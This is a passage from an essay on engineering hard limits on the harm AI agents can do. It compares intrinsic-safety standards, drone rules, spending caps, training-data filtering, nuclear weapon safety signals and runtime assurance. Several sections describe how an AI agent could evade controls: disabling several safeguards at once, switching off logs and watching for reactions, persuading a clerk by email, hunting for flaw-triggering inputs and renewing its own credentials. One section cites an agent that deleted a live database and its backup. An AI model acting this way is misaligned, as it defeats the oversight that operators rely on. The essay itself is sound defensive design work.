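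In *Experimental Safety Study on Soft-tissue Injury in Robotics*, Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues (2011) fitted a robot arm with a scalpel, a kitchen knife, scissors, a steak knife and a screwdriver. The arm weighed only 14 kilograms, and Live Science's *Knife-Wielding Robots Could Soon Invade the Kitchen* says its engineers designed it to work around people. Moving at 0.25 metres per second, then the recommended speed for collaborative robots, it pushed the kitchen knife 35 millimetres into a block of silicone with a force of 220 newtons.

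The arm's motion could have supplied less than half a joule, even if all 14 kilograms had been moving at full speed. Pushing a blade to that depth against a steadily rising force takes nearly 4 joules, so the motors must have supplied the rest after contact. The barrier in an intrinsically safe circuit has the same weakness, since it limits how fast energy arrives but not the total. Zanella and colleagues also warn that limiting a robot's energy is not enough, because the robot can release a permitted amount too suddenly.

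An energy limit also does not cover harm that the robot does through other objects. A weak arm can still open the wrong valve or drop a bottle of acid. Intrinsic safety has a similar gap, because an instrument that cannot ignite gas can still give a false pressure reading. In both cases the engineer has bounded one kind of harm and has to deal with the others separately.

### Small drones over people

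The US Federal Aviation Administration uses a similar approach for small drones. Its *Operation of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems over People* (2021) sets out four categories of drone that may fly over people without special permission.

| Category | Requirement for the drone | Main restriction on flights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weighs at most 0.55 pounds (250 grams) | Must broadcast its identity to linger over open-air crowds |
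| 2 | Injures less severely than a rigid object that transfers 11 foot-pounds (15 joules) | As for category 1 |
| 3 | The same, with 25 foot-pounds (34 joules) | No open-air crowds; may not linger over people except at closed sites where they have had notice |
| 4 | Has an airworthiness certificate | Must follow its approved flight manual; as for category 1 over crowds |

Consider a 1-kilogram drone flying at 15 metres per second. Its kinetic energy is

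½mv² = ½ × 1 × 15² = 112.5 joules, or 83 foot-pounds.

A solid piece of metal with this much energy would far exceed both limits. To stay below 11 foot-pounds, it would have to move slower than 5.5 metres per second, a speed it would reach by falling 1.5 metres.

But a drone bends and breaks when it hits someone, so it transfers only part of its energy. The FAA sponsored more than 500 impact tests and simulations. In one orientation, a DJI Phantom 3, a popular camera drone, needed 130 foot-pounds of impact energy to cause the same injury as a rigid object does with 11. If a 1-kilogram drone performed equally well, it could fly at nearly 19 metres per second and remain in category 2. The FAA therefore limits the severity of the injury and leaves manufacturers to show how their drones meet the limit. In 2024, it accepted a Virginia Tech test method for this purpose (FAA, 2024).

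In the same tests, small changes in the drone's orientation, or in where it hit the head, greatly changed the energy transferred. Under the rule, testers should consider the "most probable impact orientations", which is reasonable for accidents. But a fault or an attacker could make an AI pilot strike in an improbable orientation, and a bound would have to cover that case too.

The drone limits also average the risk across the population. When commenters worried about children and the elderly, the FAA replied that its average accounted for them. The intrinsic safety standard instead assumes the mixture of gas and air that ignites most easily. European regulators allow one class of drone to transfer 80 joules, more than twice the American limit for category 3. The FAA argued that the European class has extra design requirements, while the Europeans thought the American data were too cautious.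 The threshold is partly a policy decision, because physics can't determine how much injury is acceptable.

Categories 1 to 3 also ban exposed rotating parts that would cut skin, since a propeller can do this with very little energy. Electrical equipment similarly needs a temperature limit as well as a spark limit.

Manufacturers may meet the injury limit with a special flight mode, such as one that keeps the drone low when people are underneath. The rule requires that the pilot cannot leave this mode by accident. If the pilot is an AI, the designer needs to guarantee that it cannot leave the mode at all.

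Some commenters objected that the FAA was ignoring how rarely a drone might crash. The agency answered by adding category 4, in which a certificate of reliability replaces the injury limit. A manufacturer can therefore either limit the injury a drone causes when it hits someone or show that the drone is reliable enough to be unlikely to hit anyone.

### Money and numbers of actions

Money is easier to measure than injury, and a bank can cap spending without knowing anything about the AI. In the earlier refund example, a small separate account limited the losses the agent could cause, but only because the agent could not pay out more than the account held.

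Other financial agents can lose more money than they were given. An agent might sell an option that obliges the company to supply shares next month at today's price. A cap on spending would not stop the sale, because the agent receives cash for it. If the company doesn't own the shares and the price rises, it has to buy them at the new price, and the loss has no upper limit. An agent with no budget might also agree to a contract by email. The designer therefore needs to cap what the agent can owe, which depends on which of its promises other people can enforce.

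A spending cap mainly protects the owner of the account. For a few dollars, an agent could register a web address that resembles a bank's and use it to collect passwords. The cap would not limit how much money the victims lose.

Designers can also cap the number of actions. If an agent can take at most N actions, and none can do more than m of harm, the total harm is at most Nm, provided that the harms add up. Without a value for m, a limit on N does not bound the total harm. A limit of ten actions a day would probably have made no difference in the incident described earlier, in which an agent deleted a company's live database and its backup.

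Limiting how much an agent's actions affect is often better than limiting the number of actions. For example, a database could let an agent change up to 100 customer records a day, however many commands it uses. This works well if the records are similarly important, as in a mailing list. It works less well in a hospital, where changing one record, such as a note that a patient is allergic to penicillin, could seriously harm the patient.

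A cap on the number of actions can still make an accident less likely, because each action is another chance for something to go wrong. But this is behaviour-based assurance, because how likely each action is to cause an accident depends on how the agent behaves.

Making actions reversible also reduces the harm each one can do. A database might keep deleted records for 30 days, so that staff can restore them if they notice in time. But people who rely on the data can still be harmed while it is missing. If the record of a patient's penicillin allergy is gone for even an hour, a doctor might prescribe penicillin in that time.

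### The decision-energy proposal

Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, propose a general measure of how much an AI, or a person, can affect through its decisions. They call it decision-energy density and define it as

E = λ × ι × ρ,

where λ is the rate of decisions, ι is their average impact and ρ is their reach, meaning the number of places where each one takes effect. For example, an agent might change 50 prices an hour, each in 20 shops, with an average effect of $10 per shop. Its decision-energy density would be $10,000 an hour.

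Engineers can count decisions and shops, but impact is harder to measure, and Shu and Wei give no unit for it. Dollars suit a chain of shops, but it is not clear how to compare a price change with a medical diagnosis or a power cut. Without a common unit, nobody can tell whether one agent has more decision-energy than another, or whether either has too much.

Even if every impact were measured in dollars, the average would not show how large a single loss could be, which is what a designer most needs to know. Suppose one agent makes 1,000 decisions an hour that cost $10 each, while another makes 999 that cost nothing and one that costs $10,000. They have the same decision-energy density, yet only the second is dangerous to a company that can absorb small losses but not a sudden loss of $10,000. A bound therefore has to use the largest possible impact instead of the average.

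Despite its name, the quantity is also closer to power than to energy, because it measures impact per hour. The low power that the barrier let through was safe until a capacitor stored the energy, and a measure based only on rate would miss that kind of build-up.

Shu and Wei compare decision-energy with economic concepts such as market power, and do not claim that it is a physical quantity. They say that researchers still have to calibrate their model in particular industries, and they do not suggest a level of decision-energy below which serious harm is impossible.

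Their practical recommendations do not depend on measuring it. They would give AI no authority over irreversible decisions and no direct control of critical resources such as weapons or privileged passwords. They would also let it expand its own powers only at a rate set by outsiders. They state as a theorem that these three rules keep an AI's control below that of the most powerful human institution. They argue that each rule caps part of the AI's control, but they do not show that the resulting cap is lower than the human level. The rules also do not limit how many small, reversible decisions the AI can make.

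A company could still enforce much of this through an agent's permissions, but it would have to identify the irreversible decisions in advance. Shu and Wei define these as decisions with a large expected cost of reversal, and that cost can change from hour to hour. For example, restarting a hospital's server might be harmless at night but disastrous during an operation.

They also expect companies to weaken such limits in small steps, each of which seems sensible at the time. A spending cap is easier to weaken than a resistor, because raising the cap may take a manager a few seconds, whereas a technician has to replace the resistor.

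### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

A language model that only answers questions may control no machinery or money, but its developer can still try to limit what it knows by removing documents on a dangerous subject from its training data. Developers more commonly train a finished model to refuse dangerous requests or suppress the knowledge, but people can usually undo this with a few hundred steps of further training.

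O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested filtering training data, using relatively harmless biology as a stand-in for knowledge about biological weapons. They used a language model to list technical terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. A word search then passed about 92 per cent of the main training documents because they contained too few of these terms. A small classifier could review the rest and put back those that looked harmless. The filtering took less than 1 per cent as much computing as training.

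They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that are adjusted during training). For one model, they removed every document that the search had flagged, without using the classifier. For another, they used the classifier only in the last stage of training.

Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46 per cent on the standard multiple-choice test of this knowledge, when random guessing should score 25. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model never saw the options together. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge.

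The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) from the relevant literature, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood. The attack was still modest, taking about 17 hours on two processors. O'Brien and colleagues think finding good training material may be a greater obstacle than computing power. The text they used came from a project that had spent more than $200,000 on its datasets and tests.

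Giving the models the information directly was much easier. The researchers had another language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, write 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the summaries of biology papers. Filtered models answered well when they could read the relevant summary. A second safeguard, which disrupts the model's internal processing of dangerous material, prevented this. But no combination of safeguards withstood both retraining and supplied text. The researchers point out that a person with a search tool could find the same papers without the model's help, though a model might still help someone who could not understand the papers alone.

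Filtering training data also seems to work better for facts than for tendencies. Models trained without toxic text can still produce it, and some were easier to trick than unfiltered models. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because detailed scientific knowledge comes from a small number of documents, while a model can be offensive without any specific knowledge.

Removing whole documents from the training data may leave useful fragments in others. In 2019, researchers trained the language model GPT-2 on English web pages and found that it had learned some French from occasional phrases. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore removed individual tokens. They chose medicine as the subject to remove because their models were too small for informative tests of dangerous abilities. After filtering, the largest model, with 1.8 billion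 parameters, scored around chance on two medical exams and showed no noticeable loss on other subjects, including biology.

The largest filtered model learned only as much medicine as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power, a 7,000-fold slowdown. Removing whole documents gave a slowdown of about 30-fold. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging for developers of larger models. But a developer with enough computing power could overcome even a 7,000-fold slowdown.

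Current practice may be less ambitious than this research. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering out sexual content and sensitive personal data, but leaves tailored filtering for individual harms to future training.

### Whether missing knowledge is a bound

Filtering the training data makes dangerous outputs less likely, perhaps extremely unlikely, but the model can still send any sequence of words. The earlier definition of "bounded by construction" covers every output the AI could send, so filtering does not meet it and provides behaviour-based assurance instead.

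Filtering a subject out of a model's training data is harder to verify than leaving hydrogen out of an airship, which counts as inherently safe design. An engineer can test the airship's gas to confirm that it is helium, but nobody can yet confirm that a subject is missing from a model by inspecting its parameters. Developers have to ask the model questions and see whether it fails. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks give only a lower bound on the worst behaviour, since a different attack might have recovered more of the filtered knowledge. Safety cases that rely on a model's inability to do something face the same difficulty.

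A capable model might also work out facts that were filtered out of its training data by reasoning from general biology and chemistry, which filters deliberately leave in because people want help with those subjects. The models in these experiments were small, so their failure to reconstruct the missing facts is weak evidence that a much stronger model would fail.

Withholding information from a model is much more reliable when nobody can deduce that information. A model that has never had access to a random 16-digit code has a one in 10 quadrillion chance of getting it right on each guess, however intelligent the model is. If the lock allows only three attempts, the designer can calculate the risk without testing the model. Passwords and account numbers are often impossible to deduce, but researchers can rediscover the properties of a virus.

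O'Brien and colleagues suggest a design that partly uses this difference. A company could remove documents on a subject from the model's training data and keep them in a separate database, which the model could read only with a trusted user's permission. The company could enforce this restriction like any other access permission, but it would still be uncertain what the model could work out by itself.

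### Why a sentence has no ignition energy

A more basic difficulty with limiting information is that it has no equivalent of ignition energy, the minimum energy a spark needs to ignite a gas. The effect of a sentence depends on who reads it, what they already know and what they can do about it. "The tank is empty" is a trivial remark to most people, but it could kill a welder who believes it when the tank is full of petrol vapour. The sentence answers a yes-or-no question, so it carries at most one bit of information. A limit that prevented this kind of harm would therefore have to be less than one bit, and a system kept below it could not tell anyone anything useful.

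The best reply is that a spark's danger also depends on its surroundings. A spark of 100 microjoules can ignite hydrogen but not methane, so engineers set separate limits for each gas group. Perhaps designers could group the readers of an AI's output in the same way and set stricter limits for some than for others. Some harms also require a lot of information. Nobody could build a complicated weapon from a single yes or no, and a cap on the bits an AI can send would prevent it from leaking a very large file.

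This reply is persuasive for leaked files, where the designer knows what has to stay inside and how large it is, but less so for advice to the public. A reader can save one answer, combine it with another and pass both to someone with a laboratory, whereas an earlier spark does not make hydrogen easier to ignite. O'Brien and colleagues make a similar point about models that anyone can download, whose risks depend partly on the resources and goals of people outside the developer's control.

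A designer who followed the gas standard's worst-case reasoning would have to assume the most dangerous possible reader and forbid the system from sharing much of what is in an ordinary chemistry textbook. Assuming an average reader, much as the FAA averages injuries across the population, would keep the system useful but would no longer bound the harm, because the people most likely to cause a disaster are more dangerous than the average reader.

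The grouping idea works best when a machine reads the output. If a sorting machine receives "HotDog" or "Not HotDog" and can only move a photograph into one of two folders, the worst outcome is a photograph in the wrong folder. The designer can be confident of this without knowing how much information the label contains, because the sorting machine's actions are limited.

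## Which failures a limit must survive

The sorting machine's limits hold only while its parts work. Resistors burn out, wires come loose and programs have bugs, so a claim that a system cannot exceed some level of harm is incomplete until the designer says which failures the claim allows for. Designers of intrinsically safe circuits do this by counting faults.

### How the standard counts faults

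A countable fault is a failure of a part that meets the standard's construction rules, and a non-countable fault is a failure of any other part. An assessor applies at most two countable faults at once, but any number of non-countable ones, in whatever combination is most dangerous. A designer therefore cannot rely on a part that doesn't meet the rules, because the circuit has to stay safe however that part fails.

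Under the main construction rule, a part on which safety depends may generally operate at no more than two-thirds of its rated current, voltage and power (2023 edition, as reproduced by the Bureau of Indian Standards). The 300-ohm resistor in the earlier barrier would give off 2.6 watts during a short circuit, so the designer would need one rated for at least 3.9 watts.

The number of countable faults that a circuit must survive depends on its level of protection.

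| Level | Countable faults | Safety factor | Intended zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ia | None, one and two | 1.5 with none or one; 1.0 with two | 0: explosive gas present continuously or for long periods |
| ib | None and one | 1.5 | 1: explosive gas likely from time to time |
| ic | None | 1.0 | 2: explosive gas unlikely, and brief if it occurs |

To apply a safety factor of 1.5, the assessor usually multiplies the circuit's current by 1.5, or its voltage if the circuit is capacitive, before comparing it with the ignition curve. Stored energy is proportional to the square of either quantity, so the margin in energy is 2.25. With two countable faults the factor falls to 1.0, and the circuit may come right up to the curve, presumably because two such faults at once are unlikely.

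The 2006 edition, also reproduced by the Bureau of Indian Standards, required a level ic circuit to be safe only in normal operation and excluded the concept of faults in a note. The 2023 edition also applies non-countable faults when assessing sparks, but not when assessing temperature. For example, if two conductors are too close together, the assessor assumes that they touch and that any overloaded parts then fail. According to the notes on the new edition, this should change only the terminology but could alter some assessments. *Ex Explained #4* (2026), a guide from the trade association AEMT, still describes ic as safe in normal operation.

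If one fault causes others, the whole chain counts as a single fault. For example, if a diode fails and the extra current destroys a transistor, the assessor has used only one of the two faults allowed. Faults are also static, so a part that has failed as a short circuit stays that way throughout the assessment.

### Parts that cannot fail dangerously

If every part could fail in every way, two faults would defeat many designs. A designer who limited the current with transistors would need three in series for level ia, because any two might fail as short circuits. A single suitable resistor can do the same job, because the assessor assumes that it may burn out, which cuts off the current, but not that its resistance may fall. The resistor's construction has to support this assumption. For instance, a wire-wound resistor must have protection that stops the wire from unwinding if it breaks.

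The standard calls a part or connection "infallible" when the assessor may ignore a particular kind of failure. The 2006 edition's reason is that the probability of such a failure is too low to take into account, but its definition gives no figure. A part or connection must qualify through its construction. At level ia, a connector is infallible against disconnection if it has at least three independent contacts in parallel and those that remain after a fault can carry the full current.

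Simple parts face less strict requirements than complicated ones. At level ia, two parallel sets of diodes are enough to limit a voltage, even though two faults could in principle remove both. A designer who uses transistor circuits instead may need three of them if they are exposed to voltage surges. The assessor must assume that any combination of an integrated circuit's pins could be connected or disconnected. The designer cannot avoid this assumption by calculating that dangerous failures are rare, even with the methods of IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems. At levels ia and ib, the failure of a microprocessor or other programmable chip is always non-countable.

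In computing, the most reliable way to prevent an action is often to leave out a part it requires. A wrong setting can put a computer with a disabled network card online, but not one without any network hardware. In one of the 2026 incidents described earlier, a configuration error had left test machines connected to the Internet.

### Faults that someone chooses

Designing a limit to survive a set number of faults makes sense when the faults are accidental, because accidents rarely coincide. Suppose each of three protective parts has a 1 in 1,000 chance of having failed at any given time. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three have failed is 1 in a billion, so an assessor can reasonably consider at most two failures at once. But a capable AI model, or someone steering it, might disable all three on purpose, and the calculation would no longer apply because the failures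 would not be independent.

Considering at most two faults is a problem because an attacker who finds that two are not enough can look for a third. The attacker gains nothing by choosing the worst pair, because the assessor has already chosen it.

The rule that faults are static is also too lenient for an AI. Unlike a broken chip, an agent could switch off a log, wait to see whether anyone reacts, and then decide what to switch off next.

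Brewer (2009), in *The Concept of Independence in Weapon Safety*, gives the general rule for combining two protections. Brewer's presentation comes from Sandia National Laboratories, which designs safety systems for American nuclear weapons. The probability that protections A and B both fail is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A).

Suppose two protections, A and B, each fail in one accident in 1,000. Both will fail in one accident in a million only if their failures are independent. If B fails in a tenth of the accidents where A fails, both fail in one accident in 10,000. If everything that defeats A also defeats B, both fail in one accident in 1,000, which is no better than A alone.

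### Counting faults around an AI

A designer can still count faults, but only accidental ones in parts of the enforcement layer that the AI cannot influence. The designer has to allow for anything the AI might do, much as an assessor allows for any failure of a programmable chip, and that includes causing failures in the parts of the layer it can influence.

The set of environments E from the earlier definition would then include every possible failure of the parts the AI can reach, combined with at most one or two failures elsewhere.

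The refund agent from the earlier example pays from a separate account, which a clerk tops up to $20,000 each week. If the agent can email the clerk, it can ask for an extra payment and give a convincing reason. The clerk's mistakes then depend on what the agent does, so the company has to assume the clerk will transfer whatever the agent requests, perhaps the entire $10 million in the main account.

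Suppose instead that the bank automatically restores the balance to b dollars every Monday, and that the agent has no means of changing this arrangement. The most likely accident is now an extra top-up in the same week. If the company can afford to lose $50,000 in a week, rules like those for level ia would require:

- 1.5 × b ≤ 50,000 with no faults
- 1.5 × 2b ≤ 50,000 with one extra top-up
- 1.0 × 3b ≤ 50,000 with two extra top-ups

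The second and third conditions both limit b to about $16,700, so the original $20,000 is slightly too high. The company would also have to consider other faults, such as the bank mistakenly allowing an unlimited overdraft, which would remove the limit by itself. To survive two faults of this kind, the company would need two further checks, each able to block the payments on its own.

It can be hard to tell which parts are out of the AI's reach. In the incident Jarmak described, a single credential gave an agent access to both a live database and its backup, so the backup was not an independent protection. Engineers may also have accidentally introduced a flaw long before anyone installed the AI. If one input in a billion triggers the flaw, the risk may be negligible when inputs arrive at random, but the designer should assume that an AI able to search for that input will find it. An AI that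 helped write the enforcement layer's code could have influenced the layer before anyone switched it on.

People are another source of hidden dependence. Brewer warns that someone checking a colleague's work is much more likely to make errors than the colleague was, because checkers usually expect to find little wrong. A person who approves an agent's actions may well become careless in the same way after learning that a program also checks those actions. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) caution that engineers cannot assume two components will fail independently just because separate teams developed them.

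Bloomfield and Rushby also describe the "design basis threat", a specification of the worst attack that a system must withstand. Nuclear engineers use the same approach for natural events, such as the largest credible tsunami. A design basis threat is probably a better model than a fault count for the parts of an enforcement layer that an attacker can reach. But someone has to decide what a credible attack is, and Bloomfield and Rushby expect that it will be difficult to draw up a sufficiently complete list of events for AI.

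Some systems do not need this much caution. A photo classifier does not search for ways around its limits, and if nobody has a reason to steer it, the ordinary fault count may be enough.

### Accidents and intent in nuclear weapons

Sandia's public reports show how weapon designers separate protection against accidents from protection against deliberate misuse. In *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety*, Donnell (2011) counts 32 accidents with American weapons. None caused even a partial nuclear explosion, but some showed that the designers had relied on poor assumptions.

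In 1961, a bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two bombs fell from it. They went through much the same conditions as in a deliberate drop, so falling was not good evidence that anyone meant to use them. Designers had also assumed that an accident would break soldered joints, or that a short circuit to ground would disable a weapon. Later tests showed that wiring, circuit boards and switches behaved unpredictably in accident conditions. The designers had in effect assumed, without evidence, that these parts were infallible.

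Sandia now uses three principles.

- **Isolation** separates the weapon's essential parts from any energy that could set them off.
- **Incompatibility** means using energy or information that an accident will not duplicate.
- **Inoperability** means that the weapon predictably becomes unable to work. In a fire, for example, an essential part should fail permanently before the isolation does.

Donnell explains that the weapon's designers assume fire, crushing, shock and stray electricity may all occur in one accident, possibly in the worst order. They do not design for a set number of faults. The weapon should be safe even in an accident that nobody foresaw.

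The "unique signal" applies the principle of incompatibility. *The Unique Signal Concept for Detonation Safety in Nuclear Weapons* (Spray and Cooper, 1992) describes it as a sequence of events, each one of two kinds, that indicates to a safety switch that a person intends to use the weapon. One wrong event locks the switch. If both kinds of event were equally likely at every step, the chance of producing a given sequence of n events would be 1 in 2ⁿ, or about one in 17 million for 24 events.

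Spray and Cooper do not rely on that calculation, because damaged equipment is not random. It might repeat one event or alternate between the two. They describe an unsound design in which a motor had to turn through 48 steps, always in the same rotation. The sequence was long, but any fault that produced pulses in that order could have completed it. Sandia therefore chooses irregular sequences, which equipment that follows a regular pattern is even less likely to produce than a random source.

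None of this would stop a person who knew the sequence, which is usually fixed and unclassified. Spray and Cooper also say that the seal wires and similar features at the point where an operator enters the signal are meant for the "friendly fiddler", not for "a determined adversary". Security and use control, which are separate parts of the weapons programme, deal with deliberate misuse.

Some websites use a modest version of the unique signal when they ask users to type a project's name before deleting it. This prevents deletion by a slip of the mouse, but it doesn't stop an agent that can read the page. To stop an agent, the site has to require a secret code that is impossible to deduce, like the random 16-digit code discussed earlier. The code should also change after each use, in case the agent sees it.

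Spray and Cooper give Sandia's rule for storing the signal, which is to keep the sequence out of the weapon system until a person physically inserts a separate component that contains it. Brewer suggests asking which parts of the system would have to change if the signal changed. The same test works for an AI agent. If a company changes an approval code and then has to update the agent's settings, the agent had access to the code.

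Isolation carries over to AI fairly well, since a designer can keep an agent away from money or machinery. Inoperability is harder to reproduce because people can copy or restart a program, whereas a part that melts at a known temperature will melt no matter who started the fire. A company could make an agent's passwords expire, but this would achieve little if the agent could renew them.

### Whether anyone can contain a superintelligence

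Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained*, raise a theoretical objection to containing an AI far more capable than people. Suppose a program called Harm could always determine correctly whether running any given program would hurt people. For any harmless calculation T, one could write a program that runs T and then does something harmful. That program does harm only if T finishes, so Harm could be used to determine whether any given calculation finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for every calculation, so Harm cannot exist.

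The proof is sound, but it is about predicting behaviour, and limiting a program's effects does not require predicting them. A plug-in timer that cuts a computer's power after an hour guarantees that the program stops, even if nobody can tell whether it would have stopped by itself. The proof also assumes that the new program can do something harmful once T has finished. If programs on a computer can only switch a harmless lamp on and off, then every program that runs there is harmless.

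An engineer does not need an answer for every program and can refuse to run any that are too hard to analyse. This excludes some harmless programs but lets no harmful ones through. Engineers can also choose an enforcement layer simple enough to prove correct, because Turing's result does not rule out proofs about particular programs.

Conventional engineering already works largely this way. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that a reactor's protection system measures a few quantities, such as temperature, pressure and flow, and keeps them within a region engineers know to be safe, so it does not need a detailed model of the core. They criticise AI safety frameworks that rely on adjusting the model itself, comparing this to having a fox guard a henhouse.

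The designer still has to limit the right thing. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern aircraft has had an accident because its systems failed to meet their safety requirements; the mistakes were in the requirements. Before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, engineers had not properly addressed the danger of a single faulty sensor. The plug-in timer could have a similar weakness. It stops the program within an hour, but if the computer is online, the program could send a damaging email in the first minute. A guard that tried to block only damaging emails would have to predict how people would respond to them.

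## Limits that hold by themselves and limits that must react

Removing a computer's network card limits its programs without any further action, while a plug-in timer limits them only if it cuts the power when it should. Chemical engineers have long ranked safety measures by this kind of difference. In the late 1970s Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the British company ICI, argued that plants should avoid hazards where possible instead of controlling them. Engineers who followed him sorted safety measures into four kinds, listed below from most to least desirable, with examples for a reaction that can overheat and burst its vessel.

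- An inherent measure removes the hazard or makes it much smaller. Chemists could switch to a reaction that gives off too little heat to raise the pressure much.
- A passive measure works without detecting or moving anything. The vessel could have walls thick enough to hold the highest pressure the reaction can produce.
- An active measure detects trouble and responds. A pressure switch could close the valve that feeds the reactor.
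- A procedural measure relies on people. An operator could watch the pressure gauge and close the valve by hand.

Active and procedural measures are reactive limits, because they hold only if a person or device detects the problem and responds in time. The pressure switch needs a working sensor and a valve that isn't stuck. The operator needs a working gauge and valve, and must also be paying attention. The ranking is only a guide, since thick walls can corrode, and a well-maintained switch may be safer than a neglected vessel.

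A reactive limit can also fail each time the plant needs it. Suppose the pressure switch fails on average once in 10,000 demands, independently each time. If the reaction overheats once a year, nobody is likely to see a failure. If an AI controller pushes the pressure to the limit 100 times a day to raise output, the switch will fail after 100 days on average. Thick walls would hold every time, unless the repeated strain weakened the metal.

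The resistor in an intrinsically safe barrier is a passive limit. The Zener diodes are almost passive limits, because the material itself responds to a rising voltage, without a separate sensor or switch.

### Cutting off a spark before it can ignite gas

Explosion protection allows a direct comparison because engineers have built both passive and reactive versions of intrinsic safety. The ordinary, passive version limits power to about 2 watts according to *A safety switch prevents a big bang* (2010), a release from PTB, the German national metrology institute, and to between 1.5 and 5 watts according to Hennecke's *Dart fieldbus causes a sensation*. Power-i, the reactive version PTB developed with industrial partners, raises the limit to about 50 watts, enough for lighting and some motors. The manufacturer Pepperl+Fuchs, where Hennecke worked, called its version DART.

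Powder & Bulk Solids' *Intrinsic Safety without Power Limits* (2012) explains how a Power-i supply interrupts sparks. When a wire breaks or someone pulls out a plug, the voltage across the gap jumps to about 10 volts within a microsecond, and the current in the circuit changes abruptly. For the next 1 to 5 microseconds, the spark has too little energy to ignite anything. If uninterrupted, it can last up to 2 milliseconds and may draw enough energy from the supply, the cable and the connected equipment to cause ignition. The Power-i supply detects the abrupt change in current and switches off in about 1.4 microseconds.

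The length of the cable matters because electrical signals take time to travel. In a typical instrument cable they cover about 160 metres per microsecond. The change in current has to reach the supply, and the effect of switching off then has to travel back to the spark. For a cable of L metres, the total delay in microseconds is

t = 2L/160 + 1.4.

This gives 2.7 microseconds for 100 metres and 13.9 microseconds for 1,000 metres. Faster electronics could cut either time by at most 1.4 microseconds. A longer cable therefore has to carry less power. The manufacturer's figures for a 50-volt supply fall from about 50 watts at 100 metres to about 8 watts at 1,000 metres.

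A rough calculation gives similar results. At 50 volts, a 50-watt supply delivers 1 ampere. A spark with 10 volts across it then receives 10 watts, or 27 microjoules over 2.7 microseconds. With 1,000 metres of cable, the same current would deliver 139 microjoules, more than three times what can ignite hydrogen. Reducing the supply to 8 watts with the longer cable lowers the current to 0.16 amperes and the spark's energy to 22 microjoules. The calculation leaves out energy stored in the cable and equipment, which a real design must include.

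The supply comes back on after a few milliseconds, and a small store of energy keeps the instruments running until then. According to Gill's *DART and the promise of high power with intrinsic safety*, most sparks occur because people deliberately connect or disconnect equipment, so a supply that stayed off would be a nuisance.

Power-i lets connected equipment vary its current less freely than an ordinary barrier does. Each piece of equipment connects through a decoupling unit. In *Eigensichere „Power-i“-Technologie international auf dem Vormarsch*, Gerlach and Johannsmeyer, who worked on Power-i at PTB, illustrate this unit with a circuit that switches the load on gradually and limits its current. This presumably keeps ordinary switching from being mistaken for a spark or masking one. Each component also needs a safety rating for its response time, and someone has to check that the supply,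 cable and equipment are fast enough together. Gerlach and Johannsmeyer warn that more widely usable designs take more effort to build and test.

Even the standard spark test doesn't work for a Power-i supply, because it makes sparks continuously. The supply would stay off throughout and pass without having to interrupt a spark at full power. Hennecke's *Rapid switch off instead of limitation* describes two replacements from PTB: a modified tester that waits for full power before each spark, and an electronic device that simulates a spark.

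Despite the extra power, Pepperl+Fuchs no longer sells DART components for fieldbus, a type of network that carries power and data to instruments over the same cable. The company says this is because its customers still rely on an older design, not because of any safety problem.

### What the exclusions for Power-i mean

The IEC's technical specification for Power-i, TS 60079-39 (2015), excludes level of protection ia, the level intended for places where explosive gas is always or often present. It also excludes software-controlled circuits and voltages above 40 volts, so it does not cover the 50-volt figures above.

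IEC's summary of the specification gives no reason for excluding ia, but an older rule may explain it. IEC's general standard for intrinsic safety (IEC, 2006) barred designers from using transistors to limit the current into a spark at level ia. A transistor takes a moment to respond, so a brief surge can get through. If gas is always present, any sufficiently large surge could ignite it, whereas gas that is only occasionally present would have to be there at the moment of the surge.

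The same edition did allow transistors at level ia to limit power, which keeps components from overheating. Components heat up much more slowly than sparks form, so a short delay probably matters less. If this is the right explanation, the committee objected to electronics at the highest level only where they might act too late to prevent the harm.

Even the highest level, ia, does not exclude every protection that reacts. Under some conditions, the 2006 edition let designers protect a level ia circuit with three thyristors, electronic switches that have to close when the voltage rises. IEC also accepts Power-i at level ib, the next level down.

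The specification may exclude software partly because the committee began with fairly simple uses of Power-i. Gerlach and Johannsmeyer explain that a standard for every possible use would have taken too long. The exclusion is therefore weak evidence that software could never detect sparks well enough. But it rules out an AI model as the spark detector for now, and the committee accepted a reactive limit only where gas is not constantly present and fixed circuits detect the sparks.

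### The harm that gets through before a limit acts

Some power supplies contain a crowbar circuit, which short-circuits the output if the voltage rises too high. Its thyristors take time to close, and meanwhile some energy reaches the hazardous area. IEC limited this "let-through" energy to 20 microjoules for group IIC, 80 for IIB, 160 for IIA and 260 for mines. The limits for IIC and mines are about half the energies at which a coil can ignite hydrogen and methane, respectively. Engineers check the let-through energy with an oscilloscope because the spark test does not suit this measurement.

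A designer can set a similar limit for an AI system. If r is the greatest rate at which the system can do harm, t is the longest time it could take to stop, and s is any harm already on its way that stopping cannot prevent, then

let-through harm ≤ r × t + s.

Suppose an agent can pay out at most $500 a minute, the company can always stop it within 20 minutes, and up to $2,000 in payments may be in the bank's queue. The agent can then lose at most $12,000. This limit holds whatever the agent does, as long as it cannot delay the stop.

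Without the limit on payments per minute, a fast response would guarantee nothing, because the agent could empty the account in a single transaction. Power-i supplies still contain fixed limits on voltage and current for the same reason. A reactive limit can be part of a bound only if a passive limit restricts how much harm the system can do before the reaction.

### A simple controller that takes over

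Engineers use a similar method, called runtime assurance, to control machines with software they cannot fully verify. A well-known version is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. A complex controller normally runs the machine, while a simple one that engineers have verified stands by. A monitor checks whether the simple controller could still prevent harm if it took over, and switches to it while it still can. The monitor does not have to assess whether the complex controller's commands are sensible.

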